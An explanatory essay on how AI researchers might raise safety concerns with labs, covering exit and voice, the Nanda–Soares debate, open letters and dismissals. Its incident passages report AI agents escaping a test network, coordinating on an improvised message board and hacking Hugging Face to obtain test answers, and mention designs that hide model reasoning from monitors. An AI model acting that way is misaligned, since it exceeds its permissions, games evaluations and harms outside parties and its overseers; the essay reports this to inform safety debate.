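# Whether and how AI researchers should raise safety concerns with the companies that employ, fund or may hire them

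## The choice a concerned researcher faces

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train the most capable general AI models, and they employ many people who think those models may prove dangerous. A researcher at one of these companies who believes some of the work is unsafe can object to a manager, appeal to the board, speak in public, resign, or take what they know to a regulator or journalist without permission. Researchers who don't yet work there face a similar choice, since a company may offer them a job or a research grant. Researchers disagree about which of these options do any good and what they owe an employer while pursuing them. A test case came in October 2026, when ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported dismissals that OpenAI attributed to a "breach of trust".

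Suppose a researcher learns that colleagues are testing a new model that can run code for hours, and that nobody is monitoring it closely enough to stop it if it reaches machines it should not touch. Few people outside the company know the model exists. She can tell the person running the test, who may know of a safeguard she has missed. She can go over that person's head to a research director, the legal department or a board committee. She can tell an outside evaluator, a regulator or a reporter, though telling any of them may break her contract. Or she can keep quiet and assume someone more senior has thought about it.

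OpenAI's staff faced a situation like this in the early summer of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in May that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) were reaching the internet without permission, and that one was using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents that were using the board to move through the company's network, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A colleague who disagreed in June would have had to argue without that hindsight, about an alarm that other competent people had already examined and judged tolerable.

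In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had switched off safeguards that restrain the released versions. As OpenAI (2026) disclosed, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software on the test network, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Until then, mostly specialists had argued over how closely to watch such systems. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI systems, published an analysis of how the agents had worked together. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, said METR's findings laid the groundwork for the first great national panic over AI safety. Days after the analysis was published, Jacob Coxon, a researcher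 at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Researchers at several companies then repeated in public what they had been telling one another in group chats, and senators called for investigations, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Discussions of the researcher's choice usually borrow terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which asked what people do when an organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave (exit), as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns, or they can stay and try to change it by objecting (voice). Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is an attachment that holds people back from leaving and so makes them more likely to object. It does not mean obedience, and a loyal member may well be the loudest critic.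 For AI companies, exit also includes refusing to join.

Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. An objection carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. If a rival would hire a researcher tomorrow and her employer would struggle to replace her, her manager has a reason to hear her out. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and whose complaints would be most effective, are often the first to go. His example was the Nigerian state railway. Dissatisfied shippers switched to lorries, and the railway lost the customers most likely to have forced an improvement. Because it could draw on public money, it hardly felt the loss of revenue. Similarly, if a safety team's most worried members resign one at a time and the company replaces them easily, their departures could weaken internal opposition without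 changing anything else.

In a 1974 essay, reprinted as Hirschman (1980), Hirschman revised two assumptions of his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, acknowledging that voice is not always a cost and exit is not always close to free. Where the public interest is at stake, people sometimes come to want protest for its own sake, because striving for a public good is the nearest available substitute for having it. He wrote that a food product loses customers when it gets less tasty but draws complaints when it becomes a health hazard. Likewise, customers tend to leave over ugly cars and complain about unsafe ones. This reasoning suggests that disputes about AI safety will produce a lot of argument inside the companies and comparatively few silent departures. Consistent with this, some AI workers joked in September 2026 that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to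 The Irish Times.

He also conceded that when a firm has spent time and money training a specialised supplier, exit wastes that investment for both of them, so both have a reason to argue before they part. A researcher who has spent three years learning one company's systems, and who holds many unvested shares in it, is much more like that supplier than like a shopper choosing oranges.

Hirschman also thought voice was especially valuable where the producer does not yet know how to supply what people want. Complaints provide details that a silent departure does not. This fits AI safety fairly well, since the companies are still working out how to contain the systems they build. A researcher who writes only "I no longer feel comfortable here" in a resignation letter gives the people running a badly monitored test no information that would help them fix it.

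The framework still needs some adjustment for AI researchers. Hirschman wrote largely about customers, who owe a shop no secrecy. A customer who stops buying bad food also stops eating it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company can still be affected by its models. Hirschman recognized this problem for public goods in general, which nobody can fully exit. An act can also be both exit and voice, as when Coxon objected while leaving and his departure drew attention to the objection.

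### Four kinds of concern

People use "safety concern" for serious complaints that otherwise have little in common. The badly monitored test can lead to at least four of them, and the sensible response is different for each.

The researcher may object to the company's whole strategy. If she thinks nobody should build such models at the present pace, perfect monitoring of this one test would not reassure her. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, said, "My overriding concern is that AI development is moving too fast." Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. A researcher can make this complaint without revealing secrets, but a company hotline cannot resolve it, because the leadership knows the strategy and chose it. One company also cannot easily act on it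 alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September 2026 that the company would slow down alongside its rivals, but The Irish Times also reported fears that an agreement among the companies to pause would invite antitrust trouble. The researcher may therefore need to persuade a legislator, and public argument or resignation makes more sense here than a report to the compliance office.

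An objection to a single risky decision is narrower and usually more urgent. Someone who wants the test stopped until the monitoring works may approve of the company in every other respect. The facts are confidential and technical, the people who can change the decision work nearby, and an answer in three months would come too late. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, raised this kind of objection when he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access for its Hugging Face inquiry. The choice is harder when the person in charge has listened and still disagrees, because the researcher may be wrong. She may have seen only one log when the on-call team saw ten.

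If the company has publicly promised to monitor every such test, the researcher no longer has to prove that the test is dangerous, only that the company's practice differs from its promise, which a non-specialist can judge. People who relied on the promise, including colleagues who took the job because of it, have some claim to know if it is broken. But the proof is usually in confidential records, and a company can often rewrite a voluntary promise more easily than keep it. Some employees have organised around this kind of complaint. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026, and one of its aims is to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments".

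Some concerns involve a breach of law. If a statute requires the monitoring, an official has the power to investigate, and a report to that official may count as a protected disclosure, which means the employer cannot legally punish the person who made it. Officials can also compel a company to hand over evidence that an employee could not safely take. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in August 2026, and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Neither step establishes that OpenAI broke any law. Few researchers are lawyers, and much of what frightens them is legal. A researcher who fears human extinction may therefore have less legal protection than one who has noticed a false entry in the accounts.

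Concerns can also change in kind over time. Someone who objects to one test, gets no answer and sees the same thing happen again may decide that the company's strategy is at fault. Coxon called his own path to resignation "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. Researchers who mistake one kind of concern for another may raise it in the wrong place. A hotline won't resolve a concern about the AI race, and a monitoring lapse that an engineer could fix within days is a poor reason to call a newspaper.

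### The terms of employment

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time, for any reason or none. The exceptions include contracts that promise more, discrimination laws that rule out certain motives, and statutes that protect certain reports. Outside those exceptions, an employer can lawfully dismiss someone simply for raising safety concerns. Even where an exception applies, the employee generally has to show that her objection was the real reason, and the employer can usually offer another. The three OpenAI researchers told Hindustan Times' Journal reporters that they had never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its policies on such information, not for raising concerns. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London,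 requires employers to have a fair reason for dismissing someone after a qualifying period.

Leaving an AI company can cost a researcher money, because these companies pay much of her salary in shares that become hers only over time, on a schedule called vesting. Vesting commonly takes four years, with nothing until the first anniversary. On those terms, a grant of 4,800 shares might vest 1,200 after twelve months and 100 in each month after that. A researcher who resigns in month eleven keeps none. One who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,800 and gives up 3,000, and she would ordinarily lose the same 3,000 if the company fired her. While the company remains private, even her vested shares are hard to sell, because she must usually wait for a sale that the company permits or for a stock-market listing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning listings within a year when the arguments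 of September 2026 broke out, so a good many employees had to weigh their objections with the prospect of a large payment soon.

Two kinds of contract limit what a researcher may say, and people often confuse them. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to share the company's non-public information, such as the fact that it ran a test with no one watching. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company. Saying "They are careless with dangerous technology" would breach it even if every fact behind the criticism had already appeared in the press. Employees normally sign the confidentiality agreement when they are hired, and it binds them after they leave. Companies more often ask for non-disparagement when employees leave, in exchange for severance pay or, in the exit papers that OpenAI abandoned in 2024, with vested shares at stake.

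Confidentiality agreements are easier to justify than non-disparagement agreements. A rival or hostile government that obtained a company's model designs could build the same thing with less care, and a researcher who fears a race has her own reasons not to speed it up. A non-disparagement agreement protects only the company's reputation. But the confidentiality agreement is the greater obstacle for the researcher with the unmonitored test, because she has promised to keep secret the details that would make her warning credible.

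### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Anyone with an account can probe a released model, but only the company and the people it lets in can examine an unreleased one. The July incident shows that models can do harm before release. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves and could tell that an AI agent was behind it, but only an investigation inside OpenAI established that the models were OpenAI's.

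Third-party evaluators such as METR examine a company's models or safety practices. They narrow the gap between what employees and outsiders know, but the company sets the terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The message board sighting in May and the alarm of 27 June both fall outside that week. The public learned of them from OpenAI's own report, but an employee who was on the team in May already knew.

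Anthropic has gone further and offered METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but it told employees not to share certain categories of information with them, including model architectures, because it considered the risk of leaks high. That concern is reasonable, though some researchers now see architecture as a source of danger. According to Hindustan Times, workers at AI companies spent part of the summer of 2026 discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer of its steps, which would leave people less to read when they try to work out what the model is doing. An evaluator who may not ask about architecture would have trouble learning of such a design before the company had built it. An employee might hear of it informally, perhaps in a garbled form, but nobody outside the company could check her account.

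## The case for raising concerns inside and staying on good terms

An employee who knows about a badly monitored test can sometimes get it fixed before anyone outside the company hears of it. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies models' internal workings to find out why they behave as they do, has argued at length for this quiet route. He says an insider can see who really makes a decision and will be listened to if her work is good, but loses some of the goodwill she has earned when she criticises the company in public. He first made this case in *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025), an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and treats AI risk as one of the world's most pressing problems. He then defended it online against people who wanted safety researchers at the labs to call publicly for a ban on the most powerful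 AI.

### What an insider can see

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that no organisation of more than about a thousand people can work as a single mind with a single goal, though people tend to picture large companies that way. Leaders delegate, various staff look after particular interests, and disagreements go up the hierarchy until they reach someone with the authority to settle them. He now thinks he was badly wrong to assume that somebody would already be working on any safety measure that was good for business, and that nobody would allow one that wasn't. Hardly anyone at such a company has the job of looking for neglected improvements, so many safety measures that nobody opposes still don't happen until a safety team takes them on.

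Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, leads DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He described the obstacles to the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, in December 2025. Gemini, Google's main model, is built as one set of weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) that must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and handling many languages. A change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly upset any of these. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, although Shah believes it does care. He advises people to treat it as apathetic rather than as the adversary many safety advocates see, and to spell out exactly what it needs to do and why this won't damage anything else it wants.

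Outsiders would struggle to do that. Nanda says his team knows which tests its colleagues trust, including some that are not public, and can try a proposal on the actual models. Outside research can still matter a good deal. When Wiblin asked which external work had helped DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood Research's studies of AI control, which examine how to monitor and restrain a model that might be working against its users. But Nanda says Redwood talks to people at the labs throughout its research, so its influence also depends partly on insiders who will listen.

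### How good work earns a hearing

Nanda thinks a safety researcher can have a lot of influence as a "neutral, trusted technical advisor", and gives Shah as an example. He wants DeepMind's safety team to say so when a claim is scaremongering, because otherwise nobody will listen to the team when something alarming does turn up. Suppose a researcher reviews four launches, calls the risk tolerable in three and objects to the last. Her objection gives her manager a reason to examine that launch closely, which it would hardly do if she had objected to all four.

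The 80,000 Hours career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) also suggests that staff spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, and says that criticism is "usually far more powerful coming from a high performer".

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is more sceptical. As Wiblin summarised her view to Nanda, technical people join these companies hoping to sway management, but that takes persuasion and coalition-building, for which they may have neither the time nor the talent. Nanda partly agreed. He said most of the people who make DeepMind safer don't influence executives directly. A few senior people do, and the rest supply them with evidence and working techniques. On this account, a junior researcher has little direct influence, and her objection may get furthest if someone better known raises it. That person will want to check her evidence first.

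### What public criticism costs

In the online argument, Nanda argued that a lab employee's public criticism may go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or it may be noticed and lose the employee influence with colleagues who resent the trouble it causes the company. He wasn't very worried about dismissal, since he expected companies to avoid creating a martyr. He feared that senior people would come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers, which would hurt the employee's fellow researchers too. He also doubted that speaking out would achieve much. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had already warned the public, and Nanda would have been surprised if more than 50 lab employees joined a call to stop.

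He thought an employee who says something inflammatory on a prominent podcast will probably lose permission to speak to the media, but risks dismissal only if she keeps giving such interviews after the company has told her to stop. Even then, the company would be punishing her for disobeying an instruction, whatever it thought of her opinions. He considered a blunt social media post much less serious than an unauthorised interview. To change minds within a lab, he preferred a widely shared internal memo, or solid examples of alarming AI behaviour posted where many colleagues would see them.

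Nanda acknowledged that this arrangement could mislead the public, because someone who took his interview as his complete opinion might draw the wrong conclusions from what he left out. He thought it was still worthwhile, partly because he expects audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back. That is a lot to expect of people who are listening to a safety researcher to find out how worried to be.

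Events have weakened one half of the dilemma, since people certainly noticed when AI company staff spoke up after the Hugging Face break-in. The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 are harder to interpret. The company's stated reason was mishandled information, which would fit Nanda's distinction between punishing an opinion and punishing a breach of the rules, but outsiders can't yet tell whether that was the real reason.

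Nanda's conclusion also depends on his beliefs about AI. He doesn't think that a ban is politically achievable or that the technical problem is so hard that every plan short of a ban must fail. Someone who disagrees with him on both points, and expects her company's course to end in catastrophe, should put less value on goodwill that leads to better monitoring. Nanda more or less accepts this, since he sees little reason for someone who thinks a ban matters most to work at a lab.

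### Which company, and which job

Staying on good terms probably achieves more at some companies than at others. In the same online discussion, an Anthropic researcher who works on making models more capable reported regularly criticising the industry's whole approach inside the company, with few social consequences. The researcher did not expect every lab to be so tolerant. Nanda wants an excellent safety team at every frontier lab, but he thinks many people would achieve little at the ones with less interest in safety. In his view, the exceptions are people who know how to get things done in an organisation, can make their own opportunities, and can work alongside people they disagree with on important questions without finding it a daily strain.

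The job matters as much as the employer. 80,000 Hours thinks some positions in safety research, information security and policy are among the most valuable anywhere. But it warns that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the development of powerful AI, and it advises readers to avoid those unless they have great confidence in the leadership. The risks it lists include contributing to systems that could cause extreme harm, losing objectivity because of money and social pressure, and the stress of repeatedly asking whether one's work is harmful.

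Koehler (2024), announcing a new version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that events since the first version had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about work at these companies. The original, from June 2023, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security among the main advantages of working there. The August 2024 version drops this from the list and advises readers that wanting to influence the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. This is a significant retreat, though 80,000 Hours still recommends some of these jobs. The organisation isn't entirely detached, since a note to the review discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

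### Writing an objection that someone can act on

People can easily agree with a statement like "I'm worried about how we monitor these agents" and then ignore it. To get a decision, a researcher should make a specific claim, attach her evidence and ask for a particular change. She should put all of this in writing, send it to the person who can make the change, and say by what date she needs an answer.

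Nanda listed what the people responsible for a model want to know before they adopt a safety technique. They ask whether it solves a problem they care about, what side effects it has, what it costs to run, and how hard it would be to fit into the existing system. An objection that answers these in advance leaves a busy manager with much less to do. The researcher who discovered the badly monitored test might write something like this to the person in charge of it:

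> Nobody reads the monitor's alerts between midnight and 8 a.m. On Monday night three of our 400 agents tried to reach machines outside the test network, and we found out seven hours later (logs attached). I'd like the monitor to pause any agent that does this until one of us checks it. I tried the rule on last week's logs, and it would have paused about four harmless agents a night, each taking roughly ten minutes to check. The code is ready for you to review and doesn't change the model. Could you decide by noon on Thursday, before the longer run starts? If you think the present setup is safe enough, I'd like to know why, and I'll put your reasons in the test log next to this note.

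The team spent about 40 minutes a night checking four false alarms. If the rule had stopped 40 harmless agents, checking them would have taken nearly seven hours, and the manager could reasonably have refused. Academic papers often omit checks for this sort of side effect, according to Nanda. He has also found that decision-makers accept finished code far more readily than requests for their engineers' time, so it helps that she has already written the rule.

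She doesn't mention human extinction, though it may be why she cares. Her manager has his own reason to agree, because an agent that leaves the test network also spoils the results. Nanda deliberately looks for this kind of overlap. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating on its tasks improves the product now and gives the company tools it could later use against more serious misbehaviour.

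Asking for the manager's reasons also gives him a chance to show that she is wrong, perhaps because a firewall she didn't know about blocked all three agents. If he refuses without a good answer, she can take the written record to his superior and not have to rely on anyone's memory of a conversation. She should keep the record on the company's own systems, because taking the logs home could breach her confidentiality agreement and shift the argument from monitoring to her conduct.

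### Whether the job changes the person

Everything so far assumes that she will still want to write such a note after three years at the company. Joe Rogero, who advises every software engineer who asks him against working at a frontier lab, doubts that she will. He argues that the pressure to advance AI distorts what lab employees think, say and choose to research, and he cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, as someone who noticed the effect first-hand. This can happen without bribes or threats. A researcher lets one objection go so that her managers will take the next one more seriously, then takes on a project they like, and each step is sensible enough. She may keep holding back for an occasion that never comes. She also has a motive to believe that she does more good inside, because that belief lets her keep her salary and her friends.

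80,000 Hours similarly warns that an employee can come to take the risks less seriously because the people around her do, without hearing a good argument for it, and that high pay makes it harder to leave when she thinks she should. Routine procedures may add to the effect. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee says that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to take on. Nanda admits that he finds it "a bit hard" to keep a very different perspective from those around him, and he advises anyone who isn't better at this than he is to avoid the less safety-minded labs.

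Still, people sometimes change their minds because their colleagues are right. A newcomer who thinks every unmonitored test is reckless may learn that some are harmless. She is then better informed, even if her change of mind looks suspicious to outsiders. Nanda asked his critics to consider whether they simply disagreed with him before concluding that his job had corrupted him. That is a fair request, especially since groups outside the labs also reward some opinions over others.

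80,000 Hours also recommends precautions, such as keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company and staying in touch with safety researchers elsewhere. It tells employees to remain ready to quit, and the 2023 version of its advice suggested having enough savings to cover six to twelve months of expenses. Shah would go further and have outside auditors examine the labs, partly because they would not be "subject to the same biases" as people who work there, as he told 80,000 Hours. This is a substantial concession to Rogero, because Shah heads a lab's safety team.

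It is hard to know how well such precautions work. The evidence of assimilation is mostly people's recollections of their own careers, and someone whose judgement has drifted will have trouble noticing. Before she starts, a researcher can write down which events would make her object and which would make her leave, and give the list to a friend outside the company. If one of those events occurs and she explains why it doesn't count, the friend can at least ask what changed.

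Rogero also argues that nobody joining a lab now could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside, because they would have to push a whole organisation against its economic incentives and survive the backlash. He may well be right, and Nanda may also be right that insiders get better safety techniques adopted. For example, the manager who received the note about night-time alerts can approve it by Thursday but cannot slow the industry down.

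Nanda later spoke publicly about the risk of human extinction. This was broadly consistent with his earlier position, since he had never argued for silence. He had given interviews while at DeepMind, choosing his words carefully and declining to give a probability of catastrophe. The tradeoff he described can also change, because a statement attracts more attention when the public is already alarmed, and its author stands out less when colleagues at other labs are also speaking. A new recruit can't assume her manager would still listen to her after she spoke publicly, since she hasn't had years to earn his trust.

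But his example does count against the idea that a researcher must choose permanently between influence inside a company and candour outside it. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which encourages AI company staff to use their influence, reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities both publicly and privately, and credits them with obtaining clarifications and commitments. It doesn't separate the effects of the private and public complaints, and the employees themselves may not know which persuaded the company.

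## The case for speaking publicly while employed

The main argument for speaking publicly while employed is that silence about risks can mislead officials and voters. They know that AI companies employ people to prevent catastrophes. When those people publicly discuss only their latest techniques, listeners may conclude that the experts have the danger under control. A researcher who disagrees but tells only her manager does nothing to correct that impression. Supporters of this argument put it to Neel Nanda in 2025, in the online dispute over his case for quiet influence.

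### What listeners make of silence

The dispute began with a post urging safety researchers at the labs to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on superhuman AI to the present race. It argued that outsiders had no way of knowing how many insiders felt that way.

Nate Soares defended the idea in the replies. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Soares saw a huge difference between a lab employee saying that AI carries a lot of risk and the same employee begging the world to shut down every lab, including her own. Lab employees often said the first, which can sound like a responsible company being careful, but hardly ever the second. Soares reported that several elected officials had taken the lack of such pleas as a sign that the labs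 weren't very worried. His account is second-hand and he is far from neutral, but officials could easily draw that inference.

Nanda thought that even if half of all lab safety staff demanded a halt, officials would still see a divided profession. The replies to the post partly support his view. The Anthropic researcher who regularly criticised the industry inside the company was about 70 per cent confident that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. An OpenAI employee opposed any pause, partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, but would happily ban dangerous kinds of superintelligence in advance. Another person opposed both a ban and a pause but still wanted colleagues at OpenAI to be able to call for one.

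Soares didn't need all insiders to agree, or even to think a ban was achievable. He expected governments that understood the problem to act somewhat more sensibly, whatever policy they chose. Disagreement among insiders is also useful to hear about, because an official who learns that a lab's safety staff are split over whether their work should continue is better informed than one who has heard only from the press office.

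### What a lab's reaction would reveal

Soares had a modest public statement in mind. A researcher on a podcast about her technical work would mention, in a friendly tone, that the whole situation is crazy and she would rather everyone stopped, then continue the interview. He compared her to the Roman senator Cato, who is said to have ended his speeches on any subject by calling for the destruction of Carthage.

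Nanda thought that doing good inside a lab was worth losing permission to speak to the media. Soares thought that losing it was a reason to work elsewhere. He argued that if a lab lets safety researchers publicise their work on condition that they don't say how alarmed they are, it is using them to reassure the public. He thought a job at such a lab was probably much worse than a researcher's next best option, since she could do technical work of similar value elsewhere. He thought the same of a lab that kept her on but quietly excluded her from decisions. He also doubted that managers who wouldn't let her state the obvious in public would listen to her in private.

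Nanda replied that the people who approve interviews are there to prevent bad headlines, and have no say in which safety techniques go into a model. Soares agreed that a first warning might be bureaucratic habit, and suggested that the researcher find out by explaining to more senior people why the danger from AI differs from an ordinary public relations problem, and asking them to overrule the press office. If they did, her colleagues would find it easier to speak, and if they refused after hearing her reasons, she would have learned something about the people who run the company. This is a good test for someone the company would hate to lose, but a junior researcher might get the same refusal without ever reaching anyone senior.

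Rob Wiblin thinks AI company employees have more power than they realise. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he wrote that the companies are scared their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit the people they need. He wants employees to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to resign and say why.

Many people find speaking publicly harder than the likely punishment would explain. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being vaguely afraid to do it at both companies, and more so at OpenAI, though in hindsight there was often nothing in particular to fear. At one point this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but was still frightened of doing anything that might get them fired. They came to think that very few people in such a company act on their own beliefs about what is safe to say, because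 nearly everyone is watching everyone else.

### Why people speak together

When people watch one another like this, a small difference between two groups can decide whether anyone speaks. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the same reasoning applies to an open letter.

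Suppose five researchers at a lab privately agree with a letter. Ana will sign it even if nobody else has. Ben will sign once one other person has, Carla once two have, Dev once three have and Eun once four have. Ana's signature leads Ben to sign, and then Carla, Dev and Eun sign in turn.

Now suppose Ben is slightly more nervous and wants to see two names before he signs. Ana still signs, but nobody else does, because Ben and Carla are waiting for a second signature and Dev and Eun are waiting for more than that.

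| Names already on the letter | People willing to be on it, if Ben needs one other | People willing to be on it, if Ben needs two others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

The letter keeps growing as long as more people are willing to sign than have already signed. In the second case, nobody is willing to follow the first signer, so the letter stops at one signature. An outsider who saw only the letters would think the first lab was full of worried people and the second had a lone crank, although four of the five people are the same in both labs and the fifth needs only one more signature before joining. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from a lab's silence about what its staff believe.

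An organiser can avoid the problem by collecting conditional signatures. She asks each person privately how many others would have to sign before they would, and publishes the letter only when she has a group large enough to meet every member's condition. In the second case, all five would sign a letter with four other names on it, so she can publish all five names at once. But the signatories must trust her with a list of people who have doubts about their employer and didn't want to be the first to say so.

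Anonymous signing addresses a different fear, that of being identified. But the organiser has to check that each signer works at the company, and an anonymous signature does little for a colleague who is waiting to see whether his manager signs. People may also want to see names because they are unsure of their own judgement and would like to know who agrees with them. For them, ten respected colleagues could matter more than a hundred anonymous ones. Similarly, when Nanda doubted that more than 50 lab employees would call for a stop, Soares thought even twelve respected people at one lab would widen what their colleagues felt able to say.

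The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was an early attempt to make speaking easier. Published in 2023, it was a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they had kept it short to help people who found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. One supporter complained that new signatures were slow to appear on the list. This delay was a real flaw, because people waiting for others to sign first couldn't see who already had.

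### A Right to Warn

The first well-known joint statement by lab employees about their own freedom to speak was *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It argued that AI companies have only weak duties to tell governments about the dangers of their systems, and none to tell the public. It also argued that until governments supervise the companies properly, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but that confidentiality agreements and the limits of whistleblower law discourage employees from speaking.

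The signatories asked the companies to accept four principles. A company should not use non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, or punish critics by interfering with shares they have already earned. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an expert independent organisation. It should let current and former staff raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. The fourth and most far-reaching principle was that a company should not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed. The signatories agreed that people should try the anonymous process first wherever an adequate one existed, and should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily.

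Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent scientists in AI, endorsed it. Only five signatories still worked at the companies concerned. Four were at OpenAI and signed anonymously. The fifth, Nanda, gave his name. He preferred to use his own influence quietly, but evidently thought that other people should be free to do otherwise.

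Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. Readers needed details to judge the accusation, but the signatories' complaint was that their contracts kept them from giving any. They had also asked for an outside organisation, which OpenAI's internal measures did not provide. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee whose members included its chief executive, Sam Altman.

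### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, a much larger group signed a letter that was far milder. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported the launch of Pacing the Frontier on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a joint slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

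On launch day, 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The total soon reached 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also reproduced an estimate that 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn and include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed.

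Nanda and the other signatories numbered more than twenty times as many as he had thought likely to call for a stop, but they had agreed to much less than that. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought governments could do more harm than good if they slowed AI carelessly, and wanted them to plan for it properly. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. All three could sign because the request was only to prepare for that possibility. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

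Soares concluded that the letter was progress but still understated the danger. He objected to the opening, which promised a dramatically better future and added that this "is not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. An organiser always has to choose between something like a blunt letter with 50 names, which shows that a minority is very worried, and a cautious one with 1,200, which shows broad agreement but not how worried each person is.

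Several signatories thought the agreement was valuable in itself. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people would know of the concern and know that everyone else knew. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in China and the United States saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The earlier dispute shows why this matters. The Anthropic researcher who favoured a moratorium would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way, but didn't believe they would act on it.

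### After Coxon's resignation

Individual employees became much blunter in September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all", The Irish Times reported. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, but there was now "a bit of a dam break".

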